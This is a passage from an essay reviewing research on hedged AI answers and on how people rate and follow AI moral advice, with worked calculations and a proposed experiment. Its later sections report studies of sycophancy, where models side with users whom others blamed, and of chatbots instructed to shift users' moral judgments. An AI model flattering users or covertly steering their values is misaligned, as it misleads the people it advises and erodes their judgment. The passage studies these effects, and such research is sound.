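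Poelitz and colleagues say that the hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. In fact, first-person hedges did improve accuracy, but that gain may depend on how unreliable the AI was. Suppose a hedge persuades a share *d* of users to put the AI's answer aside and work out their own. If the AI is right with probability *q* and users are right with probability *h* on their own, accuracy changes by

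*d*(*h* − *q*)

In the medical experiment, *h* was about 0.74 and *q* was 0.5. If a hedge on every answer had persuaded 10% of users to work alone, accuracy across all users would have risen by 2.4 percentage points. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same hedge would have lowered it by 1.6 points. In this simple model, hedging every answer raises accuracy only if users are more accurate without the AI.

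Hedging can help more when it is limited to the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI gets 90 of 100 answers right and hedges only ten, six of which are wrong. A user who works out those ten alone would get about 7.4 right, compared with the AI's four. If the AI hedged all 100 and the user disregarded them all, the user would get 74 right, 16 fewer than the AI. The 7.4 figure assumes that people do as well on the questions that are hard for the AI as on the rest, which is optimistic.

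People who doubt an answer may look it up rather than discard it, so hedging every answer could still improve accuracy by making people check everything. But they would then lose much of the time they hoped to save by asking.

Good calibration doesn't solve this problem. GPT-4.1's raw probabilities in the puzzle implied an average confidence of 97%, although it was right only 53% of the time. Poelitz and colleagues rescaled the probabilities so that the average fell to 53%, which reduced the expected calibration error from 0.44 to 0.16. But the rescaled probabilities were no better at identifying errors, with an AUC of 0.62 compared with 0.64 before.

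Even a model that is fairly good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones may have to choose between leaving many errors unhedged and hedging many right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25%. To cut that rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model has to withhold over half of its right answers. Out of 100 answers, it would withhold at least 38 of the 75 right ones and about 23 of the 25 wrong ones. If the model hedged those answers instead, more than 60% of the hedged answers would be right. Users who noticed this might reasonably start to ignore the hedges.

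The same paper cites an average AUC of 0.79 for a method that checks whether a model's repeated answers agree in meaning. That is well above the 0.5 for GPT-4.1's stated beliefs on the puzzle turns in the human study, so hedges could be better placed on some factual tasks.

### When people can't resolve the doubt

Even when a hedge is accurate, the user still has to answer the question. Poelitz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people sensibly followed an AI's recommendations more often when it displayed high confidence. Their decisions were no better, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. In the formula above, *h* was too low for the AI's doubt to help much. A seller can phone the uncle if the AI is unsure how he will react, but may have no better source if it is unsure how much weight a promise carries.

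Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it helps to show people where an AI's answer is uncertain. They gave 192 Americans, most of them graduates, eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw it as a percentage for the whole answer, as percentages on a diagram of the supporting and opposing arguments, or as red shading on individual words. Because the study used numbers and graphics, it is only indirect evidence about hedged sentences.

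None of the displays improved people's accuracy. People were right 65.7% of the time with no uncertainty display, 64.8% with shaded words, 64.6% with the diagram and 61.7% with the single percentage, and these differences were not significant. The displays also did not significantly change people's confidence in the AI's answers or their ratings of the system afterwards.

Shading words in the AI's answers significantly raised people's agreement with it, from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so people trusted the AI more but didn't get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They may have assumed that the unshaded words were confirmed. But the shading was based on how likely the model was to choose each word, and a model can choose every word of a false sentence with high probability.

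The diagram didn't change agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They clicked a link in 31.8% of cases, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web in 24.7% of cases, compared with 34.2%. They were also less confident in their own final answers, as were people who saw the single percentage. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. The displays differed in their graphics and in how the researchers estimated the uncertainty, so we can't attribute these effects to the level of detail alone.

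Many participants were already sceptical of AI, including those who were shown no uncertainty, so the displays could help less. The answers were also hard to check. One participant reported checking them carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right. The researchers conclude that on complex questions, uncertainty displays need accompanying explanations that help people understand what they are checking.

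In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool along these lines for long AI answers. It picks out the doubtful passages most worth checking, explains the concern with each and offers possible responses. In a test with 18 people, it made checking more efficient and less taxing than simple confidence cues did, but the test was too small to show much about how well the tool would work for other people and tasks.

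## How people rate and follow moral advice from AI

With no answer key to check AI moral advice against, researchers mostly ask people how good the advice is and measure how much it changes their judgments. An advisor can get poor ratings and still change people's minds, so a hedge could affect the ratings, the influence, both or neither. The main experiments below all used moral advice, but none varied only how sure the AI sounded.

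### Ratings against human experts

The Ethicist is a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) had GPT-4 answer 20 dilemmas from the column. The column published all 20 after GPT-4's release, so the model is very unlikely to have copied Appiah's replies.

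In a pilot study in autumn 2023, participants read replies by GPT-4 and Appiah without knowing who had written them. The participants were 100 people from an online panel, 69 business students and 18 specialists in ethics (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi). Some rated single replies for usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Others saw both replies to a dilemma and chose GPT-4's as the more useful one 57% of the time. The preference was clearest in the online panel (59.6%). The specialists chose GPT-4's 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made these choices, too few for us to learn much about what ethicists prefer.

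The main experiment, with 642 participants, tested whether knowing the source of advice affects how people judge it. One group saw only the dilemmas and said they would prefer advice from an AI over a human expert in 27.4% of cases. A second group read the AI's and the expert's replies with labels and found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases. A third group read the replies without labels and preferred the AI's in 53.7% of cases.

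Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise in preference for AI advice may come from a change of question rather than from reading the advice. The first group said which advisor they would prefer, while the other two said which text was more useful. The effect of the labels is easier to interpret because both groups read the same texts and answered the same question. Telling people which reply came from an AI lowered preference for it by about seven percentage points.

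Earlier studies found similar or larger advantages for AI. According to Meincke and colleagues, people in a study by Dillion and colleagues (2025) rated GPT-4o's advice as more trustworthy and more correct than advice from a representative sample of people. GPT-4o's advice also did better than The Ethicist's. In a 2023 study by Howe and colleagues, people couldn't tell ChatGPT's advice from professional columnists' advice, and they liked ChatGPT's more.

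Participants in those studies didn't know the source of the advice. When people do know, they tend to trust a human more than an AI. Landes and colleagues cite an experiment by Myers and Everett (2025) in which people rated a human moral advisor as more trustworthy than an AI that gave identical advice. According to that paper's title, people also "expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian" and distrust utilitarian advisors. Some of the distrust may therefore be about the moral theory people think an AI holds rather than its competence.

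### Hedges in the advice people rated

These ratings don't show whether people liked or disliked hedging. Meincke and colleagues tried to match the style of the replies by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's as an example. GPT-4 may have copied some of his hedging along with his tone, but they don't report how often either advisor hedged. They also acknowledge that participants judged the advice and the writing together.

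The researchers' closest evidence on commitment comes from four dilemmas in which the AI became less popular after people had read its advice. Appiah had given clear directives in these dilemmas and the AI's advice was more abstract, so perhaps people want an advisor to tell them what to do. But the researchers noticed this pattern afterwards, in four of 20 dilemmas, and those four were also less emotional than the rest. One was about moving somebody's unattended things on a beach, while some of the other 16 were about infidelity. Abstract advice can also be completely confident, as in "Always respect other people's belongings."

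In the laptop case used by Landes and colleagues, only the selfish advice, which favoured selling online, contained hedges, so the selfish and altruistic advice differed in confidence as well as content. Across all six dilemmas in their first experiment, participants rated altruistic advice at 78.9 out of 100 and selfish advice at 39.2. The content probably explains most of this difference, because people generally approve of keeping promises, but the wording could have contributed if the other selfish texts were also more tentative.

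### Influence without trust

In that first experiment, 189 people in the United Kingdom read four sentences of advice on each dilemma and then moved a slider between the selfish option (−50) and the altruistic one (50). GPT-4o wrote all the advice. The researchers told some participants this and told the others that it came from "Frederick Shields", who supposedly had a PhD in philosophy.

Answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. The advisor's name made no detectable difference, even though participants rated Shields as more reliable than the AI (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100) and, when the advice was altruistic, more trustworthy.

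Everyone in this experiment got advice, so it can't show whether the selfish texts, the altruistic ones or both changed people's minds. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, compared advice with no advice on 20 everyday dilemmas. Without advice, the estimated chance of a selfish choice in a typical dilemma was 37%. Selfish advice from an AI raised it to about 50%, and altruistic advice lowered it to 31%. When the advice was labelled as human, the figures were 47% and 27%. Both kinds of advice seem to influence choices, although the effect of altruistic AI advice was not quite statistically significant when Wolff removed people who had taken part twice (p = 0.06).

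A label is a fairly weak reason to distrust an advisor, so Landes and colleagues gave people a stronger one in their second experiment. They told 490 participants that they were testing a new system called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o with different instructions. Participants first gave their own answer to a dilemma about a laptop or a used car. They then asked AdviceAI about other problems and got either sensible advice or nonsense. For example, when one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Everyone then read a sensible text about the original dilemma and answered it again.

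After the first two exchanges, people rated the sensible AdviceAI at 38.0 and the nonsensical one at −33.4, on a scale from −50 to 50. Yet the nonsense didn't measurably reduce the influence of the final advice. According to the researchers' model, selfish and altruistic advice moved answers about 24 points apart when the earlier advice had been sensible, and about 29 points apart when it had been nonsense. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction from a loss of influence. Participants who had seen the nonsense also said they would be less willing to follow AdviceAI, although they had just followed it as much as the other participants had.

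Ratings of the nonsensical AdviceAI rose to 0.6 after people read the final text, which may have partly restored its reputation. Some readers may have decided that its advice was right this time.

People rated selfish advice lower than altruistic advice, but it changed their answers more, by 22.2 points on average compared with 14.8. However, people tended to start on the altruistic side of the scale, which left them more room to move towards the selfish end.

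*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found a similar split between how people rated chatbots and how much the chatbots influenced them. Its 53 participants each discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgments and four with a control chatbot that wasn't. Only the first chatbot changed their judgments, but participants rated both as equally likable and convincing. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest difference in ratings.

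### Recommendations without reasons

People might follow an advisor they don't trust because they find its arguments good, as Landes and colleagues point out. A third experiment, with 663 people, tested this. Its procedure was similar, but AdviceAI was always sensible in the earlier exchanges and always recommended the selfish option at the end. What varied was the support for that recommendation:

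- One group saw the same ordinary reasons as before, such as the uses of an extra $100.
- One group saw a bare recommendation to sell for more money, followed by a neutral retelling of the dilemma that made the text equally long.
- One group saw absurd reasons, for instance that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

The bare recommendation moved answers 6.9 points towards the selfish option, and the absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points the other way. Ordinary reasons weren't significantly more persuasive than no reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if it does. People don't seem to need good reasons to follow advice, though absurd ones put them off.

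The published averages imply that advice with ordinary reasons moved answers by about 10 points, compared with 7 for the bare recommendation. A rough calculation from the reported statistics suggests that groups of this size could reliably reveal only differences of about six points or more. Reasons may therefore add a little persuasion that the experiment was too small to detect, though the bare recommendation alone produced most of the shift.

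Another problem is that people who read the bare recommendation could easily have supplied the missing argument themselves, because the retelling that followed it ended by mentioning the $300 offer. Some people might also have moved towards the middle of the scale just from considering the question a second time. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed another group that read the retelling with no recommendation.

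People's accounts of their own thinking didn't match their behaviour. They rated AdviceAI highest when it gave ordinary reasons, and they said those reasons had made them rethink more. Most rejected the idea that an AI's recommendation was itself a reason to change their answer, although a recommendation without reasons had apparently changed some of their answers.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, got a similar result with a starker dilemma, the version of the trolley problem in which saving five people means pushing a stranger off a bridge. Their 1,269 participants read an answer ChatGPT gave in December 2022, which argued either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. For some participants, the researchers removed the argument and left only the recommendation. They also varied whether they called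 the source ChatGPT or a moral advisor. The table gives the share of participants who then thought it right to push the stranger.

| Source and form of the advice | After advice in favour | After advice against |
|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Adding an argument made no significant difference in any row, although people found ChatGPT's advice more plausible with one (3.95 versus 3.29 without, on a scale from 0 to 6).

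These effects are so large partly because of the study's design. The researchers chose this dilemma because advice had influenced people surprisingly strongly in their earlier work. They also analysed only people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was, which leaves out those who had barely read it. Advice may matter less in other sacrificial dilemmas. Wolff tested nine of them, comparing people who received advice with a group that received none. Advice to follow moral rules reliably influenced people, but advice to sacrifice someone for the greater good had little effect.

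Krügel and colleagues think that people welcome any way out of a moral dilemma, so they take the advice and justify it to themselves afterwards. As evidence, they note that among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT gave the advisor less moral authority but found the same words more plausible. Perhaps these participants made up for the advisor's lower authority by deciding that the argument must be good. They might also have expected very little from a chatbot and been pleasantly surprised.

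Wolff's study of everyday dilemmas fits less well with the idea that advice brings relief. People who had received advice found their decisions no easier than people who hadn't, and they felt no more certain. But a choice about a laptop is much less distressing than one about pushing somebody off a bridge, so there may have been little distress to relieve.

### When people follow the advice they find helpful

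Other results from Wolff's dissertation suggest that people are more influenced by advice they find helpful. In one study, 361 people read two short pieces of advice on each of four dilemmas, one with an AI label and one with a human label and a photograph. ChatGPT had written both, and the labels were random. When the two advisors agreed, people usually followed them. When they disagreed, people chose the AI's side about half the time, and more often if they found the AI helpful and pleasant. In a further study, people made a decision, received advice and decided again. The more helpful they found the advice, the more likely they were to change their decision.

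This doesn't have to conflict with the findings of Landes and colleagues, who deliberately lowered people's opinion of an advisor, with an AI label or a series of silly answers, and saw no loss of influence. Wolff recorded opinions that people had formed themselves. People who have just sided with the AI may call its advice helpful because they sided with it, as we would expect if Krügel and colleagues are right that people justify their choices afterwards. Helpfulness ratings would then correlate with influence even if helpfulness had no effect on anyone's decision.

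If so, a developer can't use ratings to work out how much a chatbot influences moral decisions. For example, if adding "I'm not sure, but" lowers the average rating from 5 to 4.5, users may have become more careful with the advice, or they may follow it as much as before but like it less.

Wolff's study of two advisors is also relevant to hedging because all the advice was worded as suggestions in the subjunctive, so that participants wouldn't feel pushed. They still followed it when the advisors agreed, so tentative advice can evidently influence moral decisions. But no participants saw a firm version, so we can't tell whether the tentative wording increased the advice's influence, reduced it or had no effect.

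### Effects that last for weeks

Landes and colleagues suspect that the effects of their short texts fade quickly, but the effects of conversations may last longer. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences. In the first of two experiments, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed all 20 with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them once more without the chatbot.

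The researchers wanted to separate two reasons why someone might reject a harmful act. The person may think that the harm is wrong whatever it achieves, or that it achieves too little. So in half of the dilemmas the harm does more good than bad, and in the other half it doesn't, which means that both moral theories reject it. In the usual version of this method, the strength of a person's utilitarian leaning is

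U = R₁ − R₂

where R₁ is the share of harmful acts they reject when the harm isn't worth it, and R₂ is the share they reject when it is. Their deontological leaning is

D = R₂ / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects nine out of ten acts of the first kind and four out of ten of the second has a U of 0.5 and a D of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. D is undefined for perfectly utilitarian answers, because U is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude one participant for this reason.

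Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological leaning and 0.98 in utilitarian leaning. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalised the arguments and weren't just going along with the chatbot. That's possible, but people can hold a belief for years without understanding the reasons for it, as most do with their beliefs about physics. Participants also judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their answers from two weeks earlier.

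In the second experiment, 274 Americans either discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or judged them alone, and then gave their views on 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination and the legalisation of assisted dying. The chatbots hadn't discussed any of these policies. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's deontological leaning, which was associated with less willingness to vote for each of the 11. Perhaps people who hold more strongly to moral rules are warier of new policies that might break one. The other chatbot made people more utilitarian but had no such indirect effect on their policy views, possibly because participants disagreed about what the policies would achieve.

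In the smaller study, of 53 people, the effects had grown two weeks later. That would be remarkable if it held up in a larger sample, since persuasion usually fades. The changes didn't extend to how severely people wanted to punish the acts they had judged.

All of this evidence is about hypothetical cases and stated intentions, so it may not predict what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people preferred an AI's advice to a human's, but that neither kind of advice changed their behaviour when that behaviour had incentives attached.

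### What a hedge might do to influence

If people mainly follow the recommendation in a reply, they are likely to defer to "I'm not sure, but I think you should sell the laptop online" almost as much as to "sell the laptop online", as long as the rest of the reply seems sensible. A non-committal reply gives them no recommendation to follow, so it is likely to reduce the chatbot's influence far more than a hedge does. On this view, adding hedges would do very little to stop users from deferring too much.

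People might treat a hedge in AI moral advice as a warning. They seem to stop deferring when something in the advice looks wrong, and an advisor who admits to being unsure gives them a reason to hesitate. Evidence from outside morality suggests this too. First-person hedges made people agree less often with AI answers to medical questions, and human advisors estimating strangers' weights were much less persuasive when they were unsure than when they were confident, if nobody learned the true weights.

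The second experiment by Landes and colleagues makes the warning account a little less plausible for moral advice. A series of ridiculous answers is a much stronger warning than "I'm not sure", yet people still deferred once they saw a sensible reply. The absurd reasons in the third experiment did put people off, but those reasons were part of the advice they were judging. People may discount moral advice for flaws they can see in it while ignoring what they know about the advisor.

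"I'm not sure" describes the advisor, as a bad track record does, but applies to one recommendation, as a bad reason does, so it isn't obvious how users would treat it. A standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes describes only the advisor, so it would probably have little effect. A reservation such as "I'd think again if you need the money for rent" points to a possible flaw in the specific advice and might have more effect.

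Hedging could even make advice more persuasive. Wolff used tentative wording because people sometimes resist advice that sounds like an order. Some readers may be more open to a chatbot that leaves them room to disagree. Adding a margin of error to sports forecasts made people slightly more likely to follow the advisor.

The effect probably also depends on what the user already thinks. Park and colleagues cite research suggesting that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. A seller who hoped to take the $300 might skip over the hedge, while one who felt bound by the promise could use it as an excuse to dismiss the advice. An average across both sellers would show a small effect and hide that the hedge had worked only on the seller least likely to defer.

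An AI reply that makes no recommendation may still influence people. If it lists four reasons to sell online and one reason to keep the promise, many readers would infer a recommendation to sell. Even a balanced reply might push people to settle the question too soon. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), just having the option to consult an AI made people much less likely to withhold an answer, though a chatbot that withheld its own answer could have the opposite effect.

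By the time Krügel and colleagues ran their experiment, ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on the trolley problem. They doubt that developers can rely on such neutrality, because chatbots may not recognise less famous dilemmas and because so many everyday decisions raise moral questions. A chatbot that refused to advise on any of them would be, in their words, "fairly useless".

### An experiment that varies only the hedge

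The missing experiment would need only modest changes to the design of Landes and colleagues. Participants would answer the laptop case, read one of the following replies at random and then answer again:

| Version | How the reply begins |
|---|---|
| Firm | "Sell the laptop online for $300." |
| First-person hedge | "I'm not sure, but I think you should sell the laptop online for $300." |
| Impersonal hedge | "It's unclear what the right choice is, but the better one seems to be to sell the laptop online for $300." |
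| Non-commitment | A neutral retelling of the dilemma, with no recommendation |

The first three versions would then give the same reasons. The researchers could also test all four versions without reasons and at equal length, so that the non-committal reply doesn't differ from the others in too many ways. Other participants would see a recommendation to keep the promise instead.

The non-committal group would also show how much people's answers change when they think again. Suppose that answers move 10 points towards selling online after the firm reply, 9 after the first-person hedge and 3 after the neutral retelling. Subtracting those 3 points leaves 7 for the firm recommendation and 6 for the hedged one, so people would have deferred to both almost equally. If answers moved only 4 points after the hedge, the hedge would have removed most of the recommendation's influence, as the warning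 account predicts.

The experiment would need about 600 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a hedge halves a 7-point effect. This assumes that the changes in people's answers have a standard deviation of about 22 points, a rough estimate from the statistics reported for the third experiment by Landes and colleagues. With 150 people per version, researchers could reliably detect a hedge's influence only if it removed the effect completely, and they might wrongly report that milder hedges do nothing.

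Participants would also rate how helpful the advice was and how sure the AI sounded. The second rating would show whether they noticed the hedging, which is necessary for testing either prediction. If people justify their decisions afterwards, answering again could affect their ratings, so a random half of the participants should rate the advice first. Doing so might make them read the advice more critically, but the researchers could check for that by comparing the two halves.

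The experiment would need more than one dilemma, because people may judge the same hedge differently from case to case. "I'm not sure, but I think you should save the drowning child" might seem so odd that it would lower people's trust in the chatbot, much as the sentient laptops did, but the same hedge could seem wise in a case that divides people. The researchers could also compare doubt about the facts ("I'm not sure how your uncle would take it") with doubt about the moral question ("I'm not sure how much a casual promise should count"). Doubt about the facts might lead people to look for information before they decide, so the experiment should let them do that.

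Finally, some participants should make a choice with real money at stake. They could promise to share a small bonus with another participant, learn that they can keep more of it by breaking the promise, and ask the chatbot what to do. The researchers could then see whether a hedge changes what people do with the money, as well as where they put the slider.

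## Whether the advice people rate highest does them good

Even if that experiment found that a hedge halves the influence of an AI's moral advice, we still wouldn't know whether the hedge helped anyone. Ignoring advice helps a seller if the advice was bad and hurts if it was good, but the slider barely moves in either case. To tell these cases apart, we need an account of what it means to benefit from moral advice, and philosophers disagree about that.

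### What there is to gain

In the laptop case, an epistemic benefit could be a better verdict, a better understanding of the reasons, or a level of confidence that fits those reasons. Advice could improve the seller's understanding without changing the verdict, for instance by pointing out that the uncle stopped looking for a laptop because he was counting on this one.

Advice could improve what people do without changing their minds. Many people know they should keep a promise but are hoping for an excuse not to. A flat "sell the laptop to your uncle" might help them do what they already think is right, whereas "I'm not sure, but" might give them an excuse.

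One of these can get worse while another stays the same. In an example from the philosophical literature, someone thinks, for good reasons, that it's wrong to eat factory-farmed meat. They meet a professional ethicist who agrees, and she impresses them so much that they lose track of their own reasons and now believe it only because she does. They would give the same answer before and after if we asked them whether eating the meat is wrong.

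### Whether people can borrow moral understanding

The philosopher Alison Hills made the best-known case against moral deference in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She claims that ordinary adults have good reason not to take anyone's word on moral questions, even an expert's. She starts by distinguishing knowing that an act is right from understanding why. According to *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Hills takes understanding to consist of the abilities to follow and give moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions.

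An advisor can pass on a conclusion in one sentence, but not these abilities. If a chatbot tells the seller to keep the promise because the uncle is relying on it, the seller can repeat the advice and the reason without knowing what would follow if the uncle had already bought another laptop.

Hills thinks this matters for the moral worth of an action. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* reports that she and another philosopher, McGrath, both argue that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action. It also describes a version of the argument based on Kant, who held that we should act because of our duty and not merely in line with it. A seller who hands over the laptop because a chatbot said so does what duty requires, but for a reason that has little to do with duty.

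This argument is against taking someone's word, so it still allows advice that people think through for themselves. *A plea for moral deference* notes that philosophers who share her suspicion have called moral deference "off-putting" and "fishy", though its author disagrees with them.

A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), argues against Hills's conclusion. Its author agrees with her that testimony gives us knowledge at best, and that understanding is valuable in ways that mere knowledge isn't. But it doesn't follow that we would understand more by ignoring reliable testimony. The seller could take a wise friend's word tonight, keep the promise, and work out tomorrow why keeping it was right.

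Other defenders of deference point out that relying on a better judge lowers the risk of doing wrong. This seems to me harder for Hills to answer, because our moral mistakes often harm other people.

 If the seller reasons carefully, reaches the wrong answer and sells online, it is the uncle who goes without a laptop.

*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects instead that Hills's account is too narrow. It defines moral understanding as simply the ability to know right from wrong, and argues that Hills's list of abilities can't explain why first-hand experience matters so much. Someone whose own family has let them down may see at once what a broken promise would do to the uncle, yet be very bad at explaining it.

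Deferring to an advisor makes sense only if we have good reason to think the advisor is the better judge. Most of us know someone who is wiser than we are about certain things, and we usually know this because we have watched them deal with those things for years. We have no such record for a chatbot's moral advice, and its verdicts can flip when someone retells the story from another point of view, which gives us less reason to trust them. So a person could accept moral deference in general and still think it unwise to defer to a chatbot.

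### Scoring the same hedge on both views

Suppose the laptop case and others like it have right answers, and a hundred people ask a chatbot for advice. If it doesn't hedge, they all follow its advice. If it hedges, 80 still do, while the other 20 think the problem through and reach the right answer 70% of the time. The table shows the results for a reliable chatbot and an unreliable one.

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 60% of the time |
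|---|---|---|
| People who act rightly, no hedge | 90 | 60 |
| People who act rightly, with hedge | 86 | 62 |
| Of those, people who worked out the answer themselves | 14 | 14 |

A defender of deference would compare the first two rows and conclude that the hedge does harm when the chatbot is reliable, because four more people act wrongly, and a little good when it is unreliable. Someone who agrees with Hills would care more about the last row, which was zero without the hedge, and might call the hedge an improvement in both columns.

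The last row is a generous estimate because it counts everyone who reached the right answer alone as having understood it. The hedge might instead lead those 20 people to drop the advice and do whatever they felt like, in which case Hills would have no reason to welcome the hedge either. We couldn't tell from a helpfulness rating which of these had happened.

### Higher marks for agreement

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common it is. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of these posts, the community had blamed the poster. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

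They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit disputes. Reddit users had blamed the poster in all four, but GPT-4o hadn't. Some participants read a reply that took their side, and others read one in the same style that said they were in the wrong. The first experiment (804 people) also compared a warm tone with a machine-like one, and the second (801 people) varied whether participants were told the reply came from a human or an AI.

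In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o over eight rounds. According to the preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one version of the model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

Afterwards, participants rated the AI and said how far they thought they had been in the right. They also said whether they should apologise, try to make things better and change something about themselves. The researchers combined these three answers into a measure of willingness to repair the conflict. The table shows how much higher or lower scores were after the agreeing reply than after the disapproving one. Trust was rated from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7. Every difference was statistically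 significant.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the advisor's capability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the advisor's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
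| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to the advice that left them more sure of themselves and less willing to make up with the other person in the dispute. In messages to that person, 50% of those who had read agreeing advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read disapproving advice.

It is clearer that the agreeing advice did harm in the imagined disputes than in the real ones. In the imagined disputes, Reddit users had blamed the poster, so by that standard the agreeing reply made people's judgments worse. In the real conflicts, no outsider had judged who was at fault, and the disapproving AI disapproved of everyone it advised. Some of those participants had presumably done nothing wrong, and persuading them to apologise would not have helped them.

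The experiments also had no neutral condition, so we can't tell how much of each difference came from agreement and how much from disapproval. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. A user who asks "Was I wrong to break my promise?" and gets a non-committal reply, such as two balanced lists of points for and against, may therefore conclude that the answer was no.

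### A comparison with neutral advice

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral AI. It presented several perspectives without explicitly agreeing or disagreeing with the user, so it is a fair stand-in for an AI that doesn't commit to a view. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral AI. Some of the large differences that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the disapproval, although the two teams measured different things.

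In the longest experiment, 1,364 people spent three weeks either discussing personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or using no AI. The sycophantic AI's users found their conversations more helpful than the neutral AI's users did, and were more willing to act on the advice. But the two groups didn't differ detectably in how certain they felt or in intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one might be wrong. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

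The advice that people rated more helpful therefore had no measured epistemic benefit and a small social downside. But three weeks of advice that offered several perspectives at a time left people no humbler than flattery did. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that laying out both sides will teach users to doubt themselves.

### What sycophancy can tell us about hedging

None of these experiments varied uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues varied the verdict, and an AI can deliver either verdict with or without a hedge. For example, "I'm not sure, but I think you did nothing wrong" is hedged and may still be sycophantic. But their results show that a feature of moral advice can raise its ratings while making people's judgments worse, at least by the standard of the Reddit verdicts. So how people rate a hedge doesn't show whether it helped them.

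The results also suggest that people's reaction to a hedge will depend on the verdict that comes with it. If people like to hear that they were right, a hedge spoils the pleasure. If they dislike hearing that they were wrong, a hedge softens the blow. Imagine these average ratings out of 7, which are invented:

| | Firm | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| "You were right" | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| "You were wrong" | 4.5 | 5.0 |

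Firm and hedged replies both average 5.25, so a researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that users don't care about hedging. But a chatbot trained on these ratings would sound sure when it agrees with people and unsure when it doesn't. That would also be sycophantic, because its confidence would depend on what users want to hear. An experiment on hedging in moral advice should therefore include firm and hedged versions of both replies that agree with the user and replies that disagree.

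Cheng and colleagues say that changing the style of replies is unlikely to solve the problem, because the warm and machine-like replies had similar effects on people's judgments. This is weak evidence about hedges, because "I'm not sure" weakens the claim itself, which a friendlier tone does not do.

Participants often called the agreeing AI "objective" or "fair". In the preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the disapproving AI. In the experiment that varied the source, agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the advisor was objective. If a few balanced-sounding hedges make a chatbot seem more impartial, they could make its flattery more convincing.

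### When people can't tell what helped them

Ratings of advice can be misleading even without flattery. This is easiest to see in a game, where researchers can compare players' opinions of the advice with their scores. *Tips From the Top*, by David Levari and colleagues, reports studies in which 8,693 adults played a game after getting advice from earlier players. MEL Magazine describes one in which more than 1,100 people played a word scramble, after which most said they would like advice from the top performers.

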